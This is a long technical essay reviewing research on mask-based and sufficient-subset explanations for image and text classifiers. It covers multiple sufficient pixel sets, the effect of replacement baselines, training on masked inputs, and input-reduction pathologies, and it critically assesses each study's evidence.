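Like the cat classifier, real classifiers often have several sets of input features that are each sufficient for the same prediction, so a mask may show only one of them. We would expect this if overdetermination is common, but the outputs would look the same under preemption.

### How many sufficient sets does a photograph have?

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that gave the VGG classifier at least 90% of its original score when everything else was black. Because 49 patches have about 563 trillion subsets, they used a beam search, which follows a limited number of promising candidates.

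The search starts from an ordinary heatmap of the photograph. In the widest version, each of the 15 patches with the highest heatmap values starts its own set. The search extends each set by one patch in 15 ways, runs the classifier on all 225 results and keeps the 15 with the highest scores. It repeats this until the sets reach the 90% threshold.

For 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, about a fifth of the area. It is less clear how many sets each photograph had. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets with no patch in common, or 4.51 if two sets may share one patch, and conclude that photographs tend to have several. But in their breakdown, 79% of photographs had only one set when no overlap was allowed, and 59% had only one when two sets could share a patch. They also give two and three as the most common numbers of sets, which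 is impossible if most photographs had one. If the breakdown is right, about a fifth of the photographs had two or more sets with no patch in common.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, used a different criterion. They counted a set of pixels as sufficient if the classifier's top label stayed the same, however low its score. They tested 3,923 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, another standard classifier, and found at least two non-overlapping sufficient sets in 92% of them. When they also required 90% of the original score, the share fell to 48%. The share depends on the criterion because a looser one lets smaller regions qualify, and more of these fit into one photograph.

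The number of overlapping sets can be far larger. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, and give it an entirely green image. Any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set. An image of 49 patches, where 24 are enough, has about 63 trillion such sets. All the patches have the same role in the answer, yet every minimal mask leaves out about half of them.

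Some kinds of image may have only one sufficient set. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) used a tool that can find several per image, but found no image with more than one in its medical datasets.

### Does it help to see more than one?

Shitole and colleagues developed a display called a structured attention graph. It starts with three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows how the score changes as patches are removed one at a time.

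They tested the graphs on 60 students in three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two partly hidden versions, and had to choose the version that would get the higher score. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. The other two groups, each given heatmaps from a different method, averaged 5.4 and 5.3, barely better than guessing. A later review, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), suggests that the heatmaps may have misled people into concentrating on a single explanation.

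The graphs had an advantage because students could click on an answer and see which parts of the graph overlapped with it. A group given the graphs without this feature did worse, but still significantly better than the heatmap groups. The study is good evidence that seeing several sets helps people predict how a classifier will respond to masked photographs. It did not test whether the graphs show which evidence the classifier used on the original photographs.

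### Six views of an Egyptian cat

In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) looked for sets of pixels that do not overlap, called minimal sufficient views. Their method divides the photograph into 16 regions and replaces the one that matters least to the score with the average colour of the training data. It then divides what remains into 16 new regions and repeats this until removing any region would change the label. The remaining pixels form the first view. The method then hides this view in the original photograph and searches the rest for another, continuing as long as the classifier still gives the original label.

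ResNet-101 labelled a photograph "Egyptian cat" and gave the same label to each of six partial views of it. One view showed the right eye and the stripes on the face, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. When the parts shown in all six views were hidden, the label changed to "lycaenid", a type of butterfly.

The six views together are therefore a contrastive set, which is evidence that the network used something in them. It may not have used all six, though the paper's title suggests that it did. It might have relied on the eye and the stripes on the face, with the left ear as a backup.

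The number of views also depends on the search. The same photograph had three views with 8 regions instead of 16, and seven or eight with another way of drawing the regions. Kawano and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the views of a single image.

They found a clearer pattern across many photographs. ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of the ImageNet validation photographs with one view, 80.8% of those with two, and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Across a range of classifiers, those with more views on average also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). The average number of views was a better guide to accuracy than the classifiers' average confidence.

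So the number of views reflects something about the classifier and the photograph, even if the exact count is partly an artefact of the method. But the pattern could arise even if the classifier doesn't use every view. Among the photographs labelled "pizza", those with more than five views included typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one view had no sauce or toppings, or weren't pizzas. A typical pizza has many recognisable parts, and classifiers tend to be right about typical examples.

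### Which set ends up in the mask?

When several sets are sufficient, the size penalty favours the smallest, which need not be the one that contributed most. Suppose a classifier adds up points and answers "bicycle" if the total is at least 7. In one photograph, the frame adds 12 points and fills 10% of the picture, and a wheel adds 8 points and fills 4%. Either is sufficient alone, so the smallest preservation mask shows the wheel, although the frame supplied 12 of the 20 points. If the wheel filled 12% of the picture, the mask would show the frame instead, even if each part still added the same number of points as before.

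A mask can also leave out evidence that adds to the score but isn't needed for the label. In an example from Shitole and colleagues, VGG labelled an image of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because of a fence. The score for "shopping cart" was 52% with only the fence visible, and more than 83% with the fence and its reflection. The fence alone is enough to keep the label, because the other categories share the remaining 48%. A mask can therefore leave out the reflection if it only has to keep the label, but not if it has to keep most of the score.

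The size penalty affects SEAMS, one of the newer mask methods, when a photograph contains several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries. Trędowicz and colleagues found that the mask then includes only one or a few of the objects. They rightly consider this correct behaviour for a method that looks for sufficient evidence, but a reader could easily conclude that the network ignored the other strawberries.

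A smoothness constraint can also keep a second region out of the mask, as Fong and colleagues suspected of the 2017 method. Two equal discs have about 41% more edge length than one disc of the same total area, so a penalty on edge length favours the single disc.

The mask also depends on how the search is run. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method on 1,735 photographs. They argue that starting with a circle in the centre strongly biases the search towards one type of explanation. With random starting masks, the result depended on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The result also changed when they ran the search for 10, 150 or 450 rounds instead of the usual 300. Accuracy scores averaged over a dataset hardly reflect these differences, so a method can do well on a benchmark and still give different masks for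 the same photograph.

Across different seeds, masks for classifiers trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels were on average 1.22 times as consistent as masks for ordinary classifiers. This suggests that the instability comes partly from the classifier and not only from the search.

Producing several masks makes it easier to notice surprising ones. In a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "racket", Chockler and colleagues found two sufficient sets that contained parts of a tennis racket, each with a score of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and scored 0.25. They rightly call this concerning, since the classifier can output "racket" with no racket visible. But this result does not show that the shorts contributed to the label when the racket was visible.

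### Do different networks need different pixels?

If two networks give the same label but have different masks, they may rely on different evidence. Or the region in either mask may be enough for both networks to give that label, and the search happened to find a different one for each.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using ReX, a tool based on causal responsibility. A feature's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the number of members in the smallest cause that includes it. An indispensable feature has a responsibility of 1. In the cat example, if we treat only the patches and the output as variables, each patch belongs to a cause with two members and has a responsibility of 1/2.

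Computing this exactly for every pixel is impractical, so ReX approximates it:

1. It divides the photograph into four random parts and runs the classifier with every combination of them hidden.
2. It gives responsibility to the parts in combinations that keep the label, with the amount depending on how many parts are visible.
3. It divides these parts into smaller ones and repeats the test.
4. It starts again from other random divisions, 20 in all by default, and combines the results into a map.
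5. It reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The result is an approximately minimal sufficient set. The repetition matters because the first division can greatly affect the map, according to *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024). In its example of a person standing in front of a bus, one round gives only a crude map, but further rounds reveal two peaks of responsibility, one on each side of the person.

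Kelly and colleagues found that the average set covered about 5% of the photograph for EVA Giant, a transformer with more than a billion parameters, and 23 to 25% for three older Inception networks. Set sizes differed significantly between the five architectures on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of the sizes in each group (H = 1176, p < 0.001). A Friedman test, which compares models photograph by photograph, also showed differences within every architecture except Inception. Sets for wrong answers were about 2.6 percentage points larger than those for correct ones.

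The measure of overlap was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. For the best model of each architecture, the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

Some of these figures are low because the sets differ much in size. If a set covering 5% of the photograph lay entirely inside one covering 22%, the coefficient would be only about 0.37. But a size difference does not explain the overlap of 0.29 between EVA Giant and the best ConvNeXt model, whose sets were similar in size.

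Kelly and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so every model started with the same divisions. They infer that differences in where the sets fall reflect differences in how responsibility is distributed. Using one seed makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how far one model's set would move with another seed, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement about location comes from the models. The differences in size are more convincing, since chance is unlikely to make one architecture's sets several times larger over 1,000 photographs. But a small set may mean that a model works well on heavily masked photographs, not that it used little of the original.

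### Separating real differences from accidents

Trędowicz and colleagues did measure how much masks vary for the same network. SEAMS looks for the mask that minimises

E[‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x₀)‖²] + λα.

Here x₀ is the original photograph and x̃ is the masked one, with its hidden parts replaced by a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph. A makes random changes such as cropping and rotation, and g is the output to preserve. The first term is the average squared difference between the new output and the original, so it also penalises a mask that raises the score above its original value, as the porcupine's mask did. The second term is a penalty on α, which controls how much of the photograph stays visible, with λ = 2.

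The output g can be the probability of a category, the network's internal summary of the whole image, or its internal descriptions of the separate patches. These three outputs produce different masks, so the choice of output also affects which evidence appears sufficient.

Trędowicz and colleagues used the category's probability as the output and compared masks from five seeds for each of two networks, the transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. The average correlation between masks was 0.84 within the same network and 0.27 between the two networks. The area two masks shared, divided by the total area that either covered, was about 0.6 within each network and 0.13 between them. The other two outputs gave similar results.

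This is much better evidence of a real difference than a single pair of masks would be. But the seeds changed only the random distortions during the search. Every run started from the same uniform mask, which may partly explain why the runs agreed. Starting each run from a random mask would be a harder test.

Even a repeatable difference does not show that each network needs its own region. To find out, we can give each network the pixels chosen for the other. Trędowicz and colleagues did this with 100 photographs that both networks classified correctly. They kept the 10% of pixels that each mask ranked highest and filled in the rest by interpolating from the visible pixels. The average probabilities of the correct category were:

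| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Scattered at random | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

ViT-S/16 did about as well with the pixels chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny as with its own. ConvNeXt-Tiny did worse with those chosen for ViT-S/16 than with its own, but better than with random ones. These results fit better with both networks being able to make the prediction from any of several regions, and the search consistently finding a different one for each, than with the networks needing different evidence. By contrast, much sparser pixel subsets failed to transfer between classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

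The swap has limits too. Randomly scattered pixels did well because interpolation can recover much of a photograph from them, so interpolation may also have raised some of the other scores. And 10% is several times the area that the masks typically covered, which was about 1 to 2% in the ten photographs for which Trędowicz and colleagues give sizes, so the masks alone might not transfer as well.

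A stronger comparison would find many sufficient sets for each network, starting the search from different masks, and test every set on both networks. If most of the sets found for one network were not sufficient for the other, the networks would differ in more than which set the search happened to find first.

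## How much does a mask depend on what replaces the hidden pixels?

Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so a mask has to replace the pixels it hides. The result is a new picture, usually unlike anything in the training data. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a network labelled "freight car" with a score of 0.832. The score fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches covered the background and left the car visible. The larger drop is more likely to have come from the grey patches disrupting the network than from the background being the main evidence.

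### Swirls on a cup

Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that went wrong in this way. One has intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. The other was supposed to hide a pole but has sharp marks in the sky instead. With these masks applied, the network no longer recognised either photograph correctly.

Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts reveal something about the network, but they want to describe how it behaves under normal conditions, where these patterns practically never occur. Their method therefore uses a coarse, smooth mask and shifts the photograph at random during the search. They also found that blur causes fewer artefacts than noise or a constant colour, which create sharp contrasts more easily.

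They then checked whether their masks worked only with the replacement used in the search. They blurred the masks further and cut them off at a series of thresholds, which left plain shapes without fine detail. They used these shapes to replace parts of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with blur, noise or a constant colour. The score fell quickly as the shapes grew, whichever replacement they used.

This is good evidence that the masks did not depend on a delicate pattern or on blur in particular. It is weaker evidence that they covered the right regions, because a hole in the wrong place can also lower the score. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey square across 1,000 photographs and found that it changed the score by 0.09 on average even when the square was outside the box around the object. Comparing the masks with shapes of the same size in other places would have made the check more convincing.

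### An explanation for any category

In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) tested how far a search can go without such restrictions. They point out that optimising a mask is very similar to creating an adversarial example, a picture with small changes designed to fool a network. A mask might therefore create evidence that the photograph did not contain.

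Their masks had a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, with no smoothing. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for a mask that would make the network output the category it had given the lowest probability. The search started from a plain grey picture and revealed parts of the photograph, with no penalty for revealing too much. It succeeded for every photograph on all four networks they tried. In one example, a mask over a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, produced "limousine" with a probability of 1.

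In the supplement, Wagner and colleagues repeated the test with a black image and 998 target categories, and the search again succeeded every time. This is possible because grey replaces the hidden pixels, so the mask can create a pattern by mixing black and grey in different proportions in each colour channel.

So a fine-grained preservation mask can keep the score high without showing anything about the photograph. The 100% success rate does not apply to smooth masks on a coarse grid, which can form far fewer patterns. But their smoothness also prevents them from showing fine details, such as tiny lesions in a medical scan.

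Wagner and colleagues therefore propose a different defence, which limits the network's internal activity instead of the mask's shape. Let h(x₀) be a neuron's activation on the original photograph and h(e) its activation on the masked one. If h(x₀) is positive or zero, the masked photograph should satisfy

0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x₀),

and the corresponding rule for negative activations is h(x₀) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0. If we think of neurons as detectors, the masked photograph may contain only features that the network detected in the same place in the original.

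They enforce this by running the network normally and changing only the gradients that guide the search. When a neuron exceeds its limit, they set the gradient passing through it to zero, so that gradient can't lead the search to push the neuron further. Capping the neurons directly would have changed the network they wanted to explain. With this defence, the search produced the false category for 0.2% of the photographs on VGG16 and for none on the other three networks.

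A strict version of the defence's limit would also rule out some sufficient sets that the cat classifiers from earlier didn't use, which no test based only on outputs can do. In Network 2, detecting the face (B) switched off the branch for the ears and tail (A and C). A mask that shows only A and C would switch that branch on, above its original value of zero, so the limit would reject it. The limit would also reject {B} in Network 3, where B's contribution was off. However, Wagner and colleagues restrict only the gradients, so their method does not guarantee that the final mask respects every limit.

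### No replacement is neutral

Ideally, the replacement would carry no information, and a network shown a picture made entirely of it would give every category about the same probability. Wagner and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of the output, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. For a plain grey picture, AlexNet's output was almost perfectly even across the 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet's output had the same entropy as an even split across about 59 categories, and ResNet-50's had the same entropy as an even split across about 162. Grey is therefore close to neutral for AlexNet but not for the other two networks.

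Blur has a different problem, because it leaves some of the evidence in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi had, the average score was still 0.32. If a preservation mask keeps the score high against a blurred background, the background may account for part of that score.

Black patches can even look like objects to a network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had covered a quarter of a photograph, most of the network's wrong answers had little to do with what was still visible.

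The choice of replacement affects explanations as well as predictions. The LIME method hides random sets of regions and estimates each region's importance from the changes in the network's score. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would have.

This dependence occurs even in a linear classifier, so unfamiliar pictures are not its only cause. Suppose the score is the sum of each pixel's brightness times its weight. The first pixel has a brightness of 9 and a weight of 1, and the second has a brightness of 4 and a weight of 3. If we replace them with black (brightness 0), hiding the first pixel lowers the score by 9 and hiding the second lowers it by 12. If we use a grey with a brightness of 5, hiding the first lowers the score by 4, but hiding the second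 raises it by 3. A deletion mask limited to one pixel would therefore hide the second pixel if the replacement is black and the first if it is grey. Neither choice is a mistake, because a pixel's effect on the score is measured relative to its replacement.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a linear classifier, the replacement also affects which ranking does best in tests that hide pixels in order of importance. The best ranking multiplies each weight by the pixel's value if the test sets pixels to zero, but uses the weights alone if the test adds uniform noise.

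Picard and colleagues also looked for a replacement that removes information without making the picture too unfamiliar. They measured familiarity by how close the network's internal representation of the picture was to those of other images. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information generally made the picture less familiar. The researchers proposed optimising a replacement image for each network so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

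### What should an explanation depend on?

A common complaint about masking is that we cannot tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input was unlike the training data. This complaint motivated ROAR, a test that retrains the network on masked inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the complaint is not strong enough. They argue that for a given trained network, the score unambiguously fell because the features were replaced. A network trained on masked inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different network.

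Their own argument concerns what people expect from an explanation:

1. People expect it to reflect how the network has learned to treat features as evidence for or against an output.
2. It should therefore depend on the training data and how the network learned from them. It should not depend on the random seed or on the model prior, meaning the tendencies that the designer's choices give the network before it sees any data.
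3. Masked inputs contain things that never occurred in training, so the network could not learn from the data how to respond to them. The seed and the prior therefore have a large influence on its responses.
4. Explanation methods use these responses to decide which features are important.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the explanation partly reflects the seed and the prior, while people believe it reflects what the network has learned. They call this mismatch social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

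Their example is BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, we replace the word with the mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word. Each input is one word, so every explanation compares that word's score with the same number, the score for the mask token alone. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so its score can vary with the random seed used in training. Suppose "awful" gets a negative score of 0.98 with two different seeds, but the mask token gets 0.90 with one and 0.20 with the other. The importance of "awful" is then 0.08 in the first network and 0.78 in the second, even though both give the word the same score.

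The third premise is the most open to doubt. BERT's original training did include the mask token, although without sentiment labels, and a network's response to a blurred image of a dog surely depends partly on the sharp images of dogs in its training data. How much the seed matters is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the replacement.

Their reply to the usual complaint also answers only part of it. The replacement did cause the score to fall, but it both removed the original content and added new content. We need to separate these two effects to know whether the network relied on the background of the freight car.

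### Training the network on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose training the network on masked inputs, so that the inputs used to test explanations resemble its training data. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Ideally, the copies would use the masks that the explanation method produces, but computing those can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per example.

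The new networks were only 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on average across six text datasets. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from the test examples, the new networks were up to 22.9 points more accurate, and the choice of replacement made almost no difference.

Counterfactual Training also changed the explanations. In the SNLI dataset, the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each example, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the best. Showing only the best set raised the probability of the predicted answer by an average of 1.5 points with ordinary networks, but lowered it by 15.4 points with the new ones. The other datasets showed no large change in this effect, but on all of them it became harder to find words whose removal made the probability fall sharply.

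Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets that push the probability close to 0 or 1. The SNLI result supports this. The results for removing words are less clear, because a network trained on fragments may have learned to use several clues at once, so that no small set of words is crucial. The results would then reflect a real change in the network rather than the loss of an artefact. But such a network should do better when it sees only a few words, so this change cannot explain the SNLI result.

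Counterfactual Training produces a new network, so it does not explain the original one. This is fine if people then use the new network, as Hase and colleagues intend, but it does not help anyone who must explain a decision an existing network has already made.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) goes further and trains the classifier together with a second network that produces the masks. The classifier receives each photograph twice, once whole and once with the hidden parts replaced by noise that has the same average and spread of pixel values as the photograph. Training rewards correct answers in both cases, smooth masks that hide enough of the photograph, and similar internal representations of the two versions.

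On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 was 70.2% accurate. The new classifier was 69.8% accurate on whole photographs and 68.0% on masked ones. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, from 75.5% to 67.0% with masks. The masks were not especially small, with an average value of about 0.5 in a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs.

The advantage of this design is that people can use the prediction from the masked photograph as the actual output. The classifier then has no direct access to what the mask hides, although the network that draws the mask receives the whole photograph and could pass on information through the mask's shape. Formby and colleagues say their masks show features that are sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it. Something outside the mask must have influenced the prediction for the whole photograph if it differs from the prediction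 for the masked one, and may have influenced it even if the two agree.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another approach makes the replacement look natural without changing the network. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model to fill in the hidden region based on the surrounding pixels. The aim is to estimate the network's average score over all the plausible contents of that region. The paper's method, FIDO, learns a probability of hiding each pixel by sampling many masks and filling in the pixels each one hides.

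Chang and colleagues found that generated content led to fewer artefacts than blur, noise or a constant colour. But they measured artefacts as the share of the mask that lay outside a box people had drawn around the object. This measure tests plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, since a network may well use something outside the box. One of FIDO's masks, for a photograph of a tench, highlighted part of the net around the fish, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this part was relevant to the network's output.

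Agarwal and Nguyen tested more directly how well each replacement removes an object. They replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still named the right species:

| What replaced the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Generated content removed the bird more thoroughly than blur or grey did. Noise removed it even more thoroughly, but left an obvious bird-shaped patch of static.

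The two groups disagree about whether the deletion or preservation game works better when a generative model fills the hidden pixels. Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts in deletion masks and preferred preservation masks. A deletion mask can succeed by making any of the 999 other categories more likely, while a preservation mask has to keep the score of one particular category high. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred deletion because their generative model had been trained to fill holes using the surrounding pixels, not to invent a background for an isolated object. When they showed it only a bird, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. With a generator like this, a preservation mask may seem sufficient partly because the generator has copied the evidence into the hidden area.

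Filling in the gap still explains the original network, since its parameters don't change, but it no longer tests what happens when a feature is absent. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid part of the freight car, the generator completed the car, and the score fell less than it had with a grey square. The network may have relied heavily on the hidden part, but the generator replaced it. A feature that is easy to predict from the rest of the photograph will therefore look unimportant. Chang and colleagues expected better generative models to improve their explanations. Such models would produce more natural pictures, but they would also redraw the missing part of the car more accurately.

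In Hase and colleagues' experiments with text, filling the gaps with words suggested by a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best replacement. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the other replacements used a majority vote over ten random masks per example. The language model method was so slow that it was tested with only one mask per example.

### Leaving the patch out

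Some networks don't need replacement pixels. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 does, because it slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels. A vision transformer instead divides the photograph into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its attention layers pass information between tokens, so we can hide a patch by dropping its token or by using attention masking, which stops the other tokens from receiving information from it.

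Jain and colleagues removed parts of images by blacking out patches for ResNet-50 and dropping tokens for the vision transformer ViT-S. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which part was removed, while ViT-S classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast in its own examples.

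Inputs with missing patches are also unfamiliar to a transformer trained only on complete photographs, but this seems to matter little. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches missing, ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved almost as before.

Attention masking changes the least of the remedies here, since it keeps the original parameters and adds no new content. However, it only works for transformers, and replacing a ResNet with a transformer would again mean explaining a different network. It also does not show which evidence the network used. In Network 2, removing the face turns on the branch for the ears and tail, however cleanly we remove it.

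Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the choice of replacement can matter in medicine. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 of the 1,022 scans for testing. They then compared several heatmap methods that combine the network's gradients with its activations or attention weights. For each heatmap, they hid the patches of the scan from most to least important, 5% at a time, and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process. A lower average is better because it means the confidence fell sooner. They tried four ways of hiding a patch: filling it with black, filling it with white, filling it with the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking.

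| Order of hiding | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. All the results were close to 0.33, the confidence expected from guessing among three classes. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so a few patches may have disrupted the network so badly that it hardly mattered where they were. With attention masking, every method did much better than the random order, and two did noticeably better than the others.

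Poolpol and colleagues say that when hidden patches are filled with a fixed intensity, the methods perform about the same as hiding patches at random. Their figures support this for black but not for white. Filling patches with the darkest value in each scan separated the best method from the random order almost as well as attention masking did. The best method also switched between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout depending on the replacement, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The study therefore gives little evidence that the replacement changes which method is best, but much stronger evidence that black patches can hide the differences between methods.

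Hiding random patches lowered the network's confidence least with attention masking, which left an average of 0.512, compared with 0.355 when they were replaced with black. We would expect this if attention masking removes patches without adding misleading ones. This is a better reason to trust its ranking of the methods than the wider gap between them, which does not by itself prove that the ranking is correct. The results come from one dataset and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

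## Do tiny sufficient subsets show what a network relies on?

Some sufficient sets are so small or scattered that people cannot make sense of them. A network may give the same answer when only one word of a question is left, or the same label when only 5% of an image's pixels are visible. Either the network relies on evidence that looks like nonsense to us, or the search has found a strange input that happens to produce the same output.

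### Questions with one word left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a method called input reduction. It measures the importance of each word xᵢ in a sentence x as the fall in the score f of the original answer y when that word is removed:

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ).

The method removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of each remaining word, and repeats while the answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues estimated importance from gradients to save time, and used beam search to look for the shortest possible result.

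One of their networks answered questions about a paragraph of text. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question down to "did" but left the paragraph intact. The network gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues also tested a network that answered questions about pictures and one trained on the sentence pairs of SNLI. The average reduced input had between 1.5 and 2.3 words. They then gave 200 examples from each task to crowd workers, choosing only examples that the networks had got right. The workers' accuracy was as follows (for questions about a paragraph, the figure measures overlap with the correct answer):

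| Task | Original input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Question about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

When workers compared the reduced inputs with inputs cut to the same length at random, they preferred each about half the time.

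Some of these results reveal a real fault. One paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, but the network's answer stayed the same and its confidence stayed at about 0.9. Because the rest of the question was intact, this shows that the answer did not depend on the team's name. The last version, "did practice Super?", tells us much less about the original question, because input reduction had removed six words by then.

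Feng and colleagues say that the reduced inputs resemble adversarial examples more than explanations of the original prediction. They attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training never trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on nonsense. To test this, they trained the networks further to give less confident predictions on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one percentage point, while the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. So a network's answers to fragments can change a lot while its accuracy on complete questions barely changes. On the other two tasks, the average reduced input grew by less than one word.

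### Searching by removal

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, are more optimistic about small sufficient sets. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), looks for a collection of sets S₁, …, S_K with no features in common. For a score threshold τ, the collection should meet three conditions:

1. Each set reaches the threshold by itself: f(x with only Sₖ visible) ≥ τ.
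2. No smaller part of a set reaches it.
3. The features outside the collection do not reach it.

The replacement for a hidden feature is its average value in the data. The search works backwards from the complete input:

1. Try hiding each visible feature in turn, and hide the one whose removal leaves the highest score.
2. Repeat this until every feature is hidden, and record the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored features are the first set.
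4. Hide this set in the original input and search the remaining features in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach τ.

The search carries on after the score first falls below τ because the score can rise again as more features disappear.

No single feature can be dropped from the resulting sets, because the search next hid the feature whose loss lowered the score least, and even that took the score below τ. But real networks are not monotonic, so dropping two features at once might still leave the score at or above τ. The second condition therefore holds only approximately.

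For the cat classifier from earlier, which needs either the face (B) or both the ears and the tail (A and C), the search returns {B} and {A, C}. Carter and colleagues say that a decision can be "unequivocally attributed" to such a collection of subsets, because hiding all the features in it changes the decision. Those features therefore form a contrastive set, and at least one of them is a cause of the decision or part of a cause. The set may also contain features that the network did not use, such as A and C in Network 2, where detecting the face switched off the other branch.

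The collection can also leave out evidence the network used. Suppose a classifier counts the patches it detects and answers "cat" if there are at least two. Given an image with patches A, B and C, the search returns one pair, such as {A, B}, and then stops because C alone is not enough. C is missing from the collection even though it has the same role as A and B.

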